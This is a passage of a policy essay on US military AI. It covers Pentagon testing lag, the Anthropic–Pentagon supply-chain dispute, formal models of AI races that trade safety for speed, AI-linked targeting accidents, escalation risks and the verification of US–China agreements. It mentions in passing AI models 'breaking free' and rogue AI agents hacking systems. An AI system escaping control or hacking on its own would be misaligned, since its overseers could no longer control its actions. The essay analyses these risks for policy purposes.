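The U.S. House version includes several sections on testing, which cover the deputy directors and annual reports of the Pentagon's operational testing office, a repository of test data with regional test hubs, and an alternative way to test certain programs. Another section sets autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels. None of these is the Senate framework. A year earlier, Congress gave AI its own subtitle in the part of the law on cyberspace, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and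 Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The House subcommittee used the same part for its policy on autonomous systems in 2026.

A framework will do little if nobody can test the systems it covers. The Senate committee wanted the operational testing office to make sure that autonomous systems work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", which means testing them against people who jam, deceive and change tactics. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Hegseth had already decided in 2025 to cut about half its staff.

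Congress does not have to accept the request, and the services run many tests of their own. Hegseth's argument about redundant work could be right for some of them. But the office was set up to be independent of the people who buy weapons. A program manager whose budget depends on putting a system into use has a reason to choose easy tests that an outside tester lacks. With a third of the money and more systems to check, the office would have to test fewer of them, test them less thoroughly or take longer. The lag could therefore grow even if the Pentagon met every deadline in the law.

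### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, in the absence of a law, Anthropic and the Pentagon negotiated over limits on military use of AI in a contract. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that US forces had used Claude in January in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and used it again on the first day of the war against Iran.

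The Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum in late February. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) linked it to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president require companies to put government orders first. The Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers whose products an enemy could sabotage. The two tools suit opposite situations, since a government would use the law to get a product it needs and the label to exclude one it distrusts.

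The best argument for the Pentagon is that the president and Congress, whom voters elect, should set limits on the armed forces, rather than a software company. If each vendor wrote its own restrictions, a commander using models from five vendors would have five sets of rules, and one vendor's interpretation of its contract could hold up an operation. The government also argued in court that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

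Anthropic could answer that no law settled the matter. Directive 3000.09 was the main written policy on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon could rewrite it alone. A developer also knows a good deal about where its model fails, and sellers of other products can refuse to sell for uses they consider unsafe. The Pentagon could have declined Anthropic's terms and bought from someone else, as it did when it signed with OpenAI, but the designation went further.

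Courts have disagreed about the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, with the majority accepting the government's security argument. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

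The majority's reasoning could apply to many other companies, because every vendor that updates its models can influence them. The government can reply that Anthropic is different because it openly objected to certain uses. But if objecting makes a company a risk, other vendors have a reason to keep quiet about their models' faults, and the Pentagon would know less about its own software.

Almost nine months after the ultimatum, the two courts had ruled on how the government may treat a supplier, but not on when a model is reliable enough to guide a weapon. The terms that OpenAI or another company accepts apply only to that company and can change with the next contract. A statute would apply to every vendor and to the Pentagon itself, but the Senate framework would have resolved only part of this dispute. It covered autonomous weapons in detail and was less specific about domestic surveillance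 than other Democratic proposals.

US policy remained improvised after the dispute. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that in August lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" approach while the White House worked with companies on secret safety measures. Two months later, senators from both parties proposed that the Pentagon create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The Pentagon would learn more about the models it uses from the required reports, but voluntary guidance would not resolve disputes over what a company refuses to do.

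### When a lag does harm

A late rule can be better than an early one because officials who wait can learn from real use, as the engineers on Project Maven did when they sat with analysts. If the Pentagon had written its test framework in 2023, it would probably have focused on chatbots that give wrong answers and paid little attention to agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. For a tool that summarizes meeting notes, a two-year lag may do almost no harm, because the people who attended the meeting will notice most of the mistakes.

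Delay in making rules is more dangerous when users cannot see an error in time or undo its effects. Both conditions apply to target lists. They also apply to any system that spreads quickly through the force, because one fault can then appear in hundreds of headquarters at once. By this standard, it is odd that Congress's assessment requirement depends partly on the number of users. That number reflects how far a fault could spread, but it misses tools with few users whose errors can get people killed.

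Supporters of faster fielding can argue from the same timeline that if a model becomes obsolete before its testing is finished, the Pentagon should rely on users' reports and quick updates instead. But the Pentagon would have to collect those reports, which is the purpose of the proposed incident repository, so even this approach needs some rules from the start.

A better pace would depend on the use. The Pentagon could let staff try a new model for office work immediately and test it while they use it. Software that recommends targets would need testing before its first operation and again whenever the vendor changed the model. Autonomous weapons would still need months of field trials. Section 1533 already directs the team to set levels of assessment by the risk of each use, so none of this requires a new law.

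Building a test takes much of the time, and rerunning it on a new model can be quick. CAISI and its British counterpart published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills a week after the model came out. Section 1533 requires the framework to include procedures for using other agencies' assessments, so the Pentagon could use results like these. They would not show whether a model can tell a school from a barracks, so the Pentagon also needs its own tests with military data. It could release a first version for targeting software well before June 2027 and improve it later.

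Basumallik and colleagues recommend that Congress set deadlines long enough for careful work but short enough to keep pace with the technology. They also suggest sunset clauses for strict rules, which would keep old rules from piling up but could let opponents end a useful rule by blocking its renewal.

The Pentagon could show whether the present lag is doing harm by recording when each model entered use and underwent testing, which waivers applied and what went wrong. If untested systems failed more often than tested ones, the case for earlier deadlines would be strong. If both failed equally often, the tests would need improvement before anyone demanded more of them. The comparison has to be between systems with similar uses, because officials tend to test the most dangerous systems first, and those may have the most accidents even when the tests are good.

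## Whether haste under a perceived gap raises the risk of disaster

The case for early rules assumes that haste is harmful, since policy lag would otherwise do little damage. Past US decisions offer only weak evidence that alarm makes officials drop safeguards, but none of them came during a crisis as severe as one over Taiwan would be, so the possible consequences of haste still matter.

It could do harm in three ways:

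- Accident: a poorly tested system fails and kills people its operators did not mean to attack.
- Escalation: AI leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a confrontation nobody wanted becomes a war.
- Preventive strike: a government attacks because it expects its rival's AI to bring a lasting advantage.

Better testing would prevent some accidents, but it would do little to keep a rival from launching a preventive strike, because rivals most fear AI that works.

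### A model of a race

The best-known formal treatment is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. They had in mind a race to build the first very powerful AI, not a race to field drones, but their teams face the same choice between safety and speed. The model uses these symbols:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
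- µ is the highest possible capability. When it is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- e is the enmity between teams, from 0 (they do not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).
- Δ is the lead, the difference in capability between the best team and the next.

Each team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, while a disaster is worth 0 to all.

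Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. If the laggard lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. To win instead, it must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, because it starts Δ behind. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ. The laggard is indifferent when

s − Δ = (1 − e)s,

which gives s = Δ/e. If the leader chose more safety than this, the laggard would gain by cutting corners and overtaking it. Choosing less would add risk without making the leader's win any surer. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1, which matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give.

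With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent. In the second case, the laggard could win with a safety of just under 0.3, which would make winning worth just under 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the laggard has no reason to take the extra risk.

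These percentages illustrate how much safety a lead allows and are not forecasts. Total safety lowers a team's score by one point, so a team with a lead of 0.2 can take a fifth of the full precautions without falling behind. If full testing took ten months, that would be a lead of two months. The leader can take more precautions than its lead covers only if the laggard would find losing tolerable.

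By this reasoning, the gap in public models leaves time for tests. Chinese models trail by roughly three to eight months, so even at full enmity the leader could complete a three-month test without using up more than its lead. The gap in fielded systems may be smaller or may favor China, in which case the same test would set the United States back more.

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument for racing. He wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States give up part of it to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed Washington would choose to do so, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration. Hegseth's January memo, which puts speed ahead of alignment, supports their doubt.

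### When rivals know more about each other

Better information might seem likely to calm a race. Armstrong and colleagues found that it can do the opposite. Their formulas give these results for two teams with enmity 1 and µ = 2:

| What each team knows | Safety it chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 1 | 0 |
| Only its own capability | Half its capability | 33 percent |
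| Both capabilities | The leader's safety equals its lead, up to 1 | 42 percent |

A team that knows neither side's capability has an even chance of winning, and at these values it would lose as much as it gained from a small cut in safety. Once a team learns that it is weak, it has a reason to take more risk. When both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, where the leader has to give up almost all its precautions. At lower enmity, making both capabilities public can be safer than having each team know only its own.

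This result is awkward for proposals to measure the gap with China more exactly, since the measurements might show that the two countries are close. But it depends on the assumption that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. They call capability minus safety a state's performance, k, and give state i this chance of beating state j:

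exp(m·kᵢ) / [exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)]

Here m is "decisiveness", or how much a small lead in performance matters. When m is 0, each side has an even chance of winning. A performance lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1 and 88 percent when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety returns to Δ/e.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also find that information can lower or raise the danger, because rivals may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners. In their main simulation, with enmity set at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the parameter m is above about 6.

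Their best example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and the US government expected to succeed, so it spent heavily and worked in secret. The example fits less well on safety, because the physicists checked whether a test might ignite the atmosphere and found it very unlikely.

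The race in military AI, as armed forces use it today, does not look very decisive. Leads in AI models last months, putting the models to use takes years, and wars depend on much else. If the race is not very decisive, better knowledge of the PLA should reduce the danger. A race to superintelligence could be far more decisive. The race model depends on how decisive governments believe the race to be, so an official who expects the winner to take everything has a reason to cut corners on safety even if that belief is wrong.

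It is less clear that a longer American lead would make the race safer. In the 2013 model, it always does. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a 2021 model by Eoghan Stafford and co-authors in which a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back from a risky technology until it catches up. The value of a lead therefore depends on how hostile the two countries are, which no test of AI models can measure.

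### What the models leave out

Neither model includes a government rule that sets a minimum level of safety. Adding one to the 2013 model shows why both sides of the American debate can feel that the logic supports them. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, a law that makes the leader choose a safety of 0.5 lets the laggard win with a safety of just under 0.3. The chance of disaster falls from 80 to about 70 percent, but the country with the rule loses the race. If the rule bound both teams, the leader would win with a safety of 0.5.

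The basic versions of both models also describe a single race with one finish, whereas real armed forces update their software for decades and so can learn from near misses and respond to each other's restraint. Only the winner's safety matters in these versions, so they fit a single great invention better than two armies that both field AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore try a version in which the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster. Each side then invests less in safety, because it bears the full burden of its own precautions while its rival shares the benefit.

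Mistaken beliefs are a more serious omission. If the true lead and enmity are both 0.4, the leader could choose total safety. But if it wrongly believes its lead is only 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.5 and accepts an even chance of disaster for no gain. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the American missile buildup as an example of private information, but the missile gap better fits the case of mistaken belief.

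In both models, safety work only slows a team down. For weapons this is often false, because a test that finds a fault also makes the weapon work better. On the other hand, a disaster in the models hurts every team equally. When targeting software fails, the victims are usually foreign civilians, and the officials who chose the pace may lose very little. Those officials therefore have less reason to be careful than the teams in the models.

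### Accidents so far

The most closely examined failure involving a military AI system is the February 28, 2026 strike on the Iranian school in the town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, fewer than the 175 in some reports, and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In late October the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry. Central Command, which oversees US forces in the Middle East, had held a first version since April, according to lawmakers cited by KEYT, a California television station.

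The public therefore knows the inquiry mainly through leaks, which disagree about AI. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. But the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) recounts Bloomberg's September interviews with officials involved in the review. The headline mentions only AI, but the officials also cited flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts.

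The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, suggests how these causes fit together. Years earlier, an analyst had noticed changes at the site and written a note, but the military's intelligence systems did not share data, and the people choosing targets missed the note. Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken about 167 hours, or seven people working around the clock for a day. A large headquarters could do that, but only if it had the staff and commanders gave them the time.

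None of this shows that haste over China caused the strike. Maven was almost nine years old, and Hegseth's memo had been in force for only seven weeks. The pace that day came from the start of a war with Iran. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, points instead to the administration's 2025 decision to end a program that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Hegseth was making "lethality" a priority at the time. Current and former officials told Allam that the program's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the following year. They may be right, but some of them were defending their own program.

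Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI amplifies existing failures. This explanation fits the leaks better than blaming the software or the staff alone. Supporters of faster adoption can reply that connected databases would have revealed the analyst's note. Central Command seems to have accepted both points. It tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

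Similar mistakes happen without AI. In August 2021, according to Lawfare, a US strike in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified them. An Air Force review blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. Haste probably contributed too, but American forces were rushing to prevent a second bombing during the evacuation of Kabul, not to keep up with a technological rival.

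Older automated weapons offer clearer evidence about machines, because investigators published their findings. In 2003, Patriot air defense batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile, and its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A Pentagon advisory board later criticized the system's largely automatic operation, in which crews learned to trust the software. The Patriot had been in service for almost two decades, so a rushed introduction was not the problem.

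No public case yet shows the whole sequence, in which fear of China leads officials to skip a test and the untested system then kills people. This is only weak evidence that haste is safe, because much of the relevant AI is new, armed forces keep many failures secret, and the Pentagon may not recognize that AI caused some of them.

### Escalation and other countries' wars

Haste has compromised safeguards in at least one crisis between nuclear powers. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the US Air Force rushed its first Minuteman missiles to readiness at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. The political scientist Scott Sagan found that only one launch control center was working and that the missiles had no coded locks, so a single crew could physically have launched them without authorization. This is good evidence that officials under pressure cut corners, but no launch followed, so dropping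 a safeguard does not always lead to harm.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, August 2026), a paper on how wars outside the great powers could draw them in, cites Sagan's finding. It models the risk as the product of four factors: how often such wars occur, how often great powers back opposite sides, how often this creates pressure to escalate, and how often leaders fail to contain that pressure. The risk is very sensitive to the last factor. If leaders contained 98 of every 100 dangerous moments instead of 99, the risk would double.

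The Cold War produced dozens of proxy wars, and none became a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues credit crisis management, which relied on established channels and on having hours to decide. They note that US warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. Those alarms did not come from proxy wars, so they are only indirect evidence of how dangerous such wars were. The record between the United States and China is worse, because the Korean War began between Koreans and led to American and Chinese soldiers fighting each other.

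AI could take away some of the time that helped leaders contain earlier crises. Rendall and colleagues warn that automated warfare leaves leaders less time, and that they may rely too much on systems an enemy can manipulate. AI could also improve early warning and help leaders understand a crisis sooner. The overall effect probably depends on whether governments use AI to check alarms, which gives people more time, or to answer attacks automatically.

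Other countries' wars also speed up the competition, and they can widen a perceived gap even when neither Washington nor Beijing tests a new weapon. Russia's Lancet drones have used Nvidia modules to recognize targets, and a Ukrainian system flagged about 12,000 Russian targets a week in 2024. China supplies an estimated 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and it trades battlefield lessons with Russia, Iran and North Korea. Armed forces elsewhere have moved money into drones and defenses against them.

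Kempkey and colleagues are nearly certain that such wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, but much less sure that this makes a great-power war more likely. In Ukraine, cheap drones and constant surveillance have exposed massed armored attacks to severe losses. If AI mostly helps defenders, its spread could make an invasion of Taiwan less attractive.

### Striking before a lead becomes decisive

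A preventive strike looks worthwhile to a government if p × q × L is greater than W, where p is the chance that the rival's AI will bring it lasting dominance, q is the chance that an attack would prevent this, L is the loss from being dominated, and W is the loss from the war. If W were half of L, a government that put p and q at 0.7 each would narrowly decide against attacking, because p × q would be 0.49, just under the threshold of 0.5.

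Rendall and colleagues give reasons to think that p could rise. Some analysts fear that AI will learn to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would leave a country unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Rendall and colleagues also note that Washington risked nuclear war over Cuba rather than accept what it saw as a dangerous shift in power. Taiwan makes the problem worse because it is disputed territory and produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

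But there are strong reasons not to attack a rival's AI program. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures might protect submarines and launchers. Spies might also steal any breakthrough before it became decisive. Cyberattacks might fail to stop the program, and bombing data centers in a nuclear-armed country could bring retaliation as harmful as the domination the attack was meant to prevent.

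Past cases also give reason for caution. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations discussed attacking China's nuclear program before its first test in 1964 but decided against it, even though China could not yet have retaliated with a nuclear weapon.

For the military AI now in use, p is very small, because a lead of a few months in models will not bring lasting dominance and a lead in fielding grows slowly enough for a rival to respond. The danger would become serious if one government believed the other was close to superintelligence. This route to disaster depends on beliefs more than any other, and public talk of an imminent, decisive victory could strengthen those beliefs.

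### Spiral or deterrence

Hurrying seems foolish if China is arming out of fear, but sensible if China is waiting for a weakness to exploit. In 1976 Robert Jervis contrasted two accounts of such rivalries. In the spiral account, both states face a security dilemma, and firmness makes matters worse. In the deterrence account, one state wants to change the status quo and will take what it can, so weakness invites attack. The usual examples are the July crisis of 1914 for the spiral account and the concessions to Hitler at Munich in 1938 for the deterrence account.

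Two years later Jervis explained when arms competition is most dangerous:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive weapons look alike | Most dangerous, since even peaceful states have reason to arm and strike early | States still alarm each other, but can protect themselves at a tolerable cost |
| Offensive and defensive weapons look different | Aggression is tempting, but peaceful states can recognize each other | Safest |

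Defensive and offensive uses of military AI look very alike, and it is uncertain whether the technology gives attackers or defenders the advantage. Ukraine's experience on land suggests that it favors defense, while tools for breaking into networks may favor attackers. The most dangerous case is one where the uses look alike and attackers have the advantage. Officials who assume that the first to strike will win are treating that case as certain.

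Paul Huth found that deterrence failed to prevent escalation in 41.4 percent of 58 cases in which great powers had committed themselves to defending allies. It worked better when the defender could deny the attacker a quick victory and when it answered threats in kind without bullying. Both findings suggest that forces ready to fight are more useful for deterrence than a theoretical lead in technology. As a recent example of weakness inviting attack, Kempkey and colleagues cite Azerbaijan's move against Armenian-held territory in 2023, when Russia, Armenia's protector, was busy in Ukraine.

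The evidence that arms races cause war is also mixed. Early research found that wars often followed rapid buildups. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite later work by Susan Sample, who found no such link for nuclear buildups or for races between bitter rivals. By contrast, Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2011 study that found races are most dangerous when a rivalry already exists. Both studies' descriptions of rivals fit the United States and China. Even a clear correlation would not show that arms races cause war, because governments that expect a war tend to arm for it.

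The two accounts differ more on how much to arm than on whether to test. Even if China is waiting for a weakness, an American commander gains little from software that fails in its first battle. The deterrence account justifies skipping a test only if the delay from testing would leave a period of weakness that Beijing could see and use. A long delay in the drones meant to defend Taiwan might do that, but a few months' delay in one planning tool is unlikely to.

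### Evidence that would decide

Researchers could start with the PLA's reactions to visible American steps, such as the January 2026 memo and the $54.6 billion request for autonomous warfare. If the spiral account is right, Chinese units should respond by requesting more AI, setting shorter deadlines and requiring less testing. If deterrence is working, China should take fewer military risks around Taiwan. Researchers need to record both kinds of response, because Beijing could arm faster and behave more cautiously at the same time. They would also need to know the PLA's earlier plans, since a purchase that follows an American announcement may have been planned years before it.

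Chinese records of why leaders held back or went ahead would be the best evidence, but outsiders may not see them for decades. In the meantime, war games could help by having two groups of Chinese specialists play the same Taiwan crisis, one facing a small, well-tested American AI force and the other a larger, hastily fielded one. If the larger force made players more cautious, that would support the deterrence account. If it led to more early strikes, that would support the spiral account. Players risk much less than real leaders, so the results would be suggestive at best.

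American restraint would test the spiral and deterrence accounts better than American haste, because both accounts allow for a Chinese buildup when the United States speeds up. Suppose Washington announced that it would delay one class of autonomous weapon until tests were complete, and kept its other defenses of Taiwan in place. If the PLA slowed its own version, that would support the spiral account, while speeding up to exploit the delay would support the deterrence account. If nothing changed over several such cases, Beijing would probably be following its own plans, and American haste would influence China less than either account implies.

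## Whether the two countries can agree on limits while they compete

A country that slows down alone risks falling behind, while a limit that binds both countries would roughly preserve their relative positions. Washington and Beijing have announced four understandings on AI since 2024. Only two of them concern weapons, and none is a treaty.

### What the two governments have announced

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their summaries of the meeting. The commitment was easy to make, since neither had said it wanted a machine to make that decision. It also didn't cover software that warns leaders of an attack or recommends targets. The Senate committee's nuclear launch provision would put the US commitment into law.

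Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the progress with China "a breaking of the seal" on AI, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). He urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the talks, but they did not seem interested. That changed in the spring of 2026, when the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments.

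The Cipher Brief reported that around the Beijing summit in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a protocol on AI best practices, meant to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. The protocol is aimed at groups such as criminals and terrorists, so it does not limit either country's military. Beijing instead announced a dialogue between the two governments, with no date. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that Washington had issued no similar statement.

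The September summit in Washington produced the best-documented agreement. The White House and China's State Council used nearly identical sentences to announce a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry added that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). None of these measures limits the AI that either country can build or use.

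Bessent made the broadest claim on November 20, the day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Lawder and Chiacu quote him as saying in the same sentence that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He then said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

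These three promises would have different effects. Suppose a Chinese officer orders 80 drones to attack a port, and the drones choose their own targets when they arrive. The first promise would forbid this, because AI decides what to hit without a person. Under the second, it depends on whether the attack counts as one major action or as 80 small ones. The third would allow it, because an officer ordered the launch. Neither military would have to change much under the third promise. Hegseth says humans already make the lethal decisions in American operations.

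China's official news agency gave a vaguer account. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article covers Taiwan, drugs and online fraud but does not mention military decisions, and it presents the statement on AI as Xi's view rather than an agreement. Summit summaries omit a lot, so Bessent may still be right. But Beijing published the nuclear promise in 2024, which makes its silence about a broader one more noticeable.

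Neither government has released a text of the Shenzhen understanding, defined "major" or "involved", or proposed a way to check compliance. More than a week after the summit, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The Treasury secretary announced the understanding in a television interview, but the Pentagon would have to turn it into orders.

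### Who needs to be ahead

Bessent argued in May that China was willing to hold serious talks "because we are in the lead", and doubted the same discussions would happen "if they were this far ahead of us". The argument has some logic, since a country that is behind has more reason to want limits, and the country ahead can offer restraint in exchange for something. He repeated part of the argument after Shenzhen, saying American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

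Chinese commentators also attribute the other side's interest in talks to weakness. According to Asia Times (2026), they said Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and they cited the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July.

The timing does not fit Bessent's explanation well. American models were ahead throughout 2025, but the September 2026 talks were the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). A lead was therefore not enough to start talks. The new factor in 2026 was Mythos, a model much better than earlier ones at breaking into computer systems. Bessent could answer that Beijing briefly faced an American tool it could not match, which is a kind of lead.

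Cold War history only partly supports the view that a country won't agree to limits while it is behind. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control that would have left it without one. The first treaty limiting long-range missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up. But the two countries agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963, when the United States was well ahead. A country that is behind may accept a rule that reduces a danger to everyone and still refuse one that would keep it behind.

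Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat who works on technology, wants talks that do not depend on who leads. In November he called for "permanent, serious" dialogue in the next Congress (DiMolfetta and Robles, *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*, 2026). He argued that the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment gave a related reason in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). He wrote that Chinese models will probably soon match the American ones that find security holes, and that people can misuse a model no matter where its developer is based.

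Former US officials made a more self-interested case for safety talks in July, arguing that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Someone who wants the US to stay ahead could accept this argument, though Chinese officials presumably hope to learn about American weaknesses too.

The fear that Walkinshaw describes is of accidents and third parties, not deliberate military use. Chinese leaders can fear a rogue agent in their own water systems and still want a reliable one that can disable American water systems in a war. Shared fear is therefore a good basis for the May protocol and the incident channel, but a weaker one for the Shenzhen understanding, which would restrict weapons that work as their owners intend.

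People who doubt the race story also hope that regular cooperation will weaken suspicion on both sides, as it should if American talk of a race pushes China to compete. There is little sign of that so far. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) on the day the two presidents met in Shenzhen. But six months of talks is a short trial, and the two governments might have imposed harsher restrictions without them.

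The next year should help show which of these explanations is right. By December, British testers had found a Chinese model about as good at hacking as one that Anthropic released in June. If Bessent is right, Beijing should lose interest in talks as Chinese models catch up, but if Walkinshaw is right, it should become more interested, because Chinese laboratories will have dangerous models of their own to worry about.

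### Why military AI is hard to verify

Cold War treaties mostly limited things that inspectors could count. Suppose a treaty requires each of a country's 1,000 drones to have a part that stops it from firing without an operator's approval, and the country has secretly removed the part from 50. Inspectors who examine 60 drones chosen at random have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one violation. The country would need weeks to reinstall the parts before each visit, and satellites might notice the work.

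If the restriction is in software instead, the same inspection proves very little. The owner can install the approved version on all 1,000 drones before the inspectors arrive and replace it the night they leave. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. A later match would show that the file was the same, but not that the drone was running it or that the owner had no other drones.

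Human involvement is even harder to see from outside. A strike looks the same whether an officer studied the target for ten minutes or approved it after two seconds. Speed can be a clue, because if a force hit 500 moving targets in a minute, few people would believe that someone had considered each one. At slower speeds, an observer cannot distinguish careful judgment from a habit of approving whatever the machine recommends.

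Records kept inside the system could help inspectors check whether it obeys the rules, because they would show what the software recommended and how long the officer took to decide. But they would also reveal what the sensors can detect, how the army chooses targets and which tricks fool the software. An enemy could use this to hide its forces. More revealing inspections therefore also tend to expose more about how to defeat the system.

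As a partial solution, each army could regularly give the other a digital fingerprint of its logs, which reveals nothing about their contents. After a disputed strike, it could disclose only the relevant entries, and the other side could use the fingerprint to check whether anyone had altered them since. This would catch later forgery, but not entries that were false when written or operations that were never logged. Also, neither army seems likely to disclose its targeting records during a war.

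Governments have previously made agreements they could not verify, with mixed results. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other. Neither could check that the other had complied, and either could have reversed the change within minutes, so the agreement was mainly a gesture of goodwill. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons that had no inspections, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history.

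A promise about hacking is easier to monitor than a limit on autonomous weapons. Hackers leave traces on their victims' computers, but the wreckage from a drone strike doesn't show whether the drone or an officer chose the target. In 2015 Xi Jinping told Barack Obama that China would not steal trade secrets to help its companies. The following year, the security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in Chinese intrusions, although the fall had begun well before the promise. American officials later accused China of breaking the promise.

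### Measures that need less trust

Because strict limits are hard to verify, much current diplomacy concerns confidence-building measures, which aim to prevent misunderstandings without limiting what either side can build.

| Measure | What it could reveal | What it would leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Whether the other government answers, and how fast | Whether its answer is true |
| Incident notification | Which failures it is willing to admit | How many it hides |
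| Shared definitions | Which systems each side thinks a promise covers | Whether either side keeps the promise |
| Exchanges on testing | How the other side looks for faults | Whether it tests its weapons that way |

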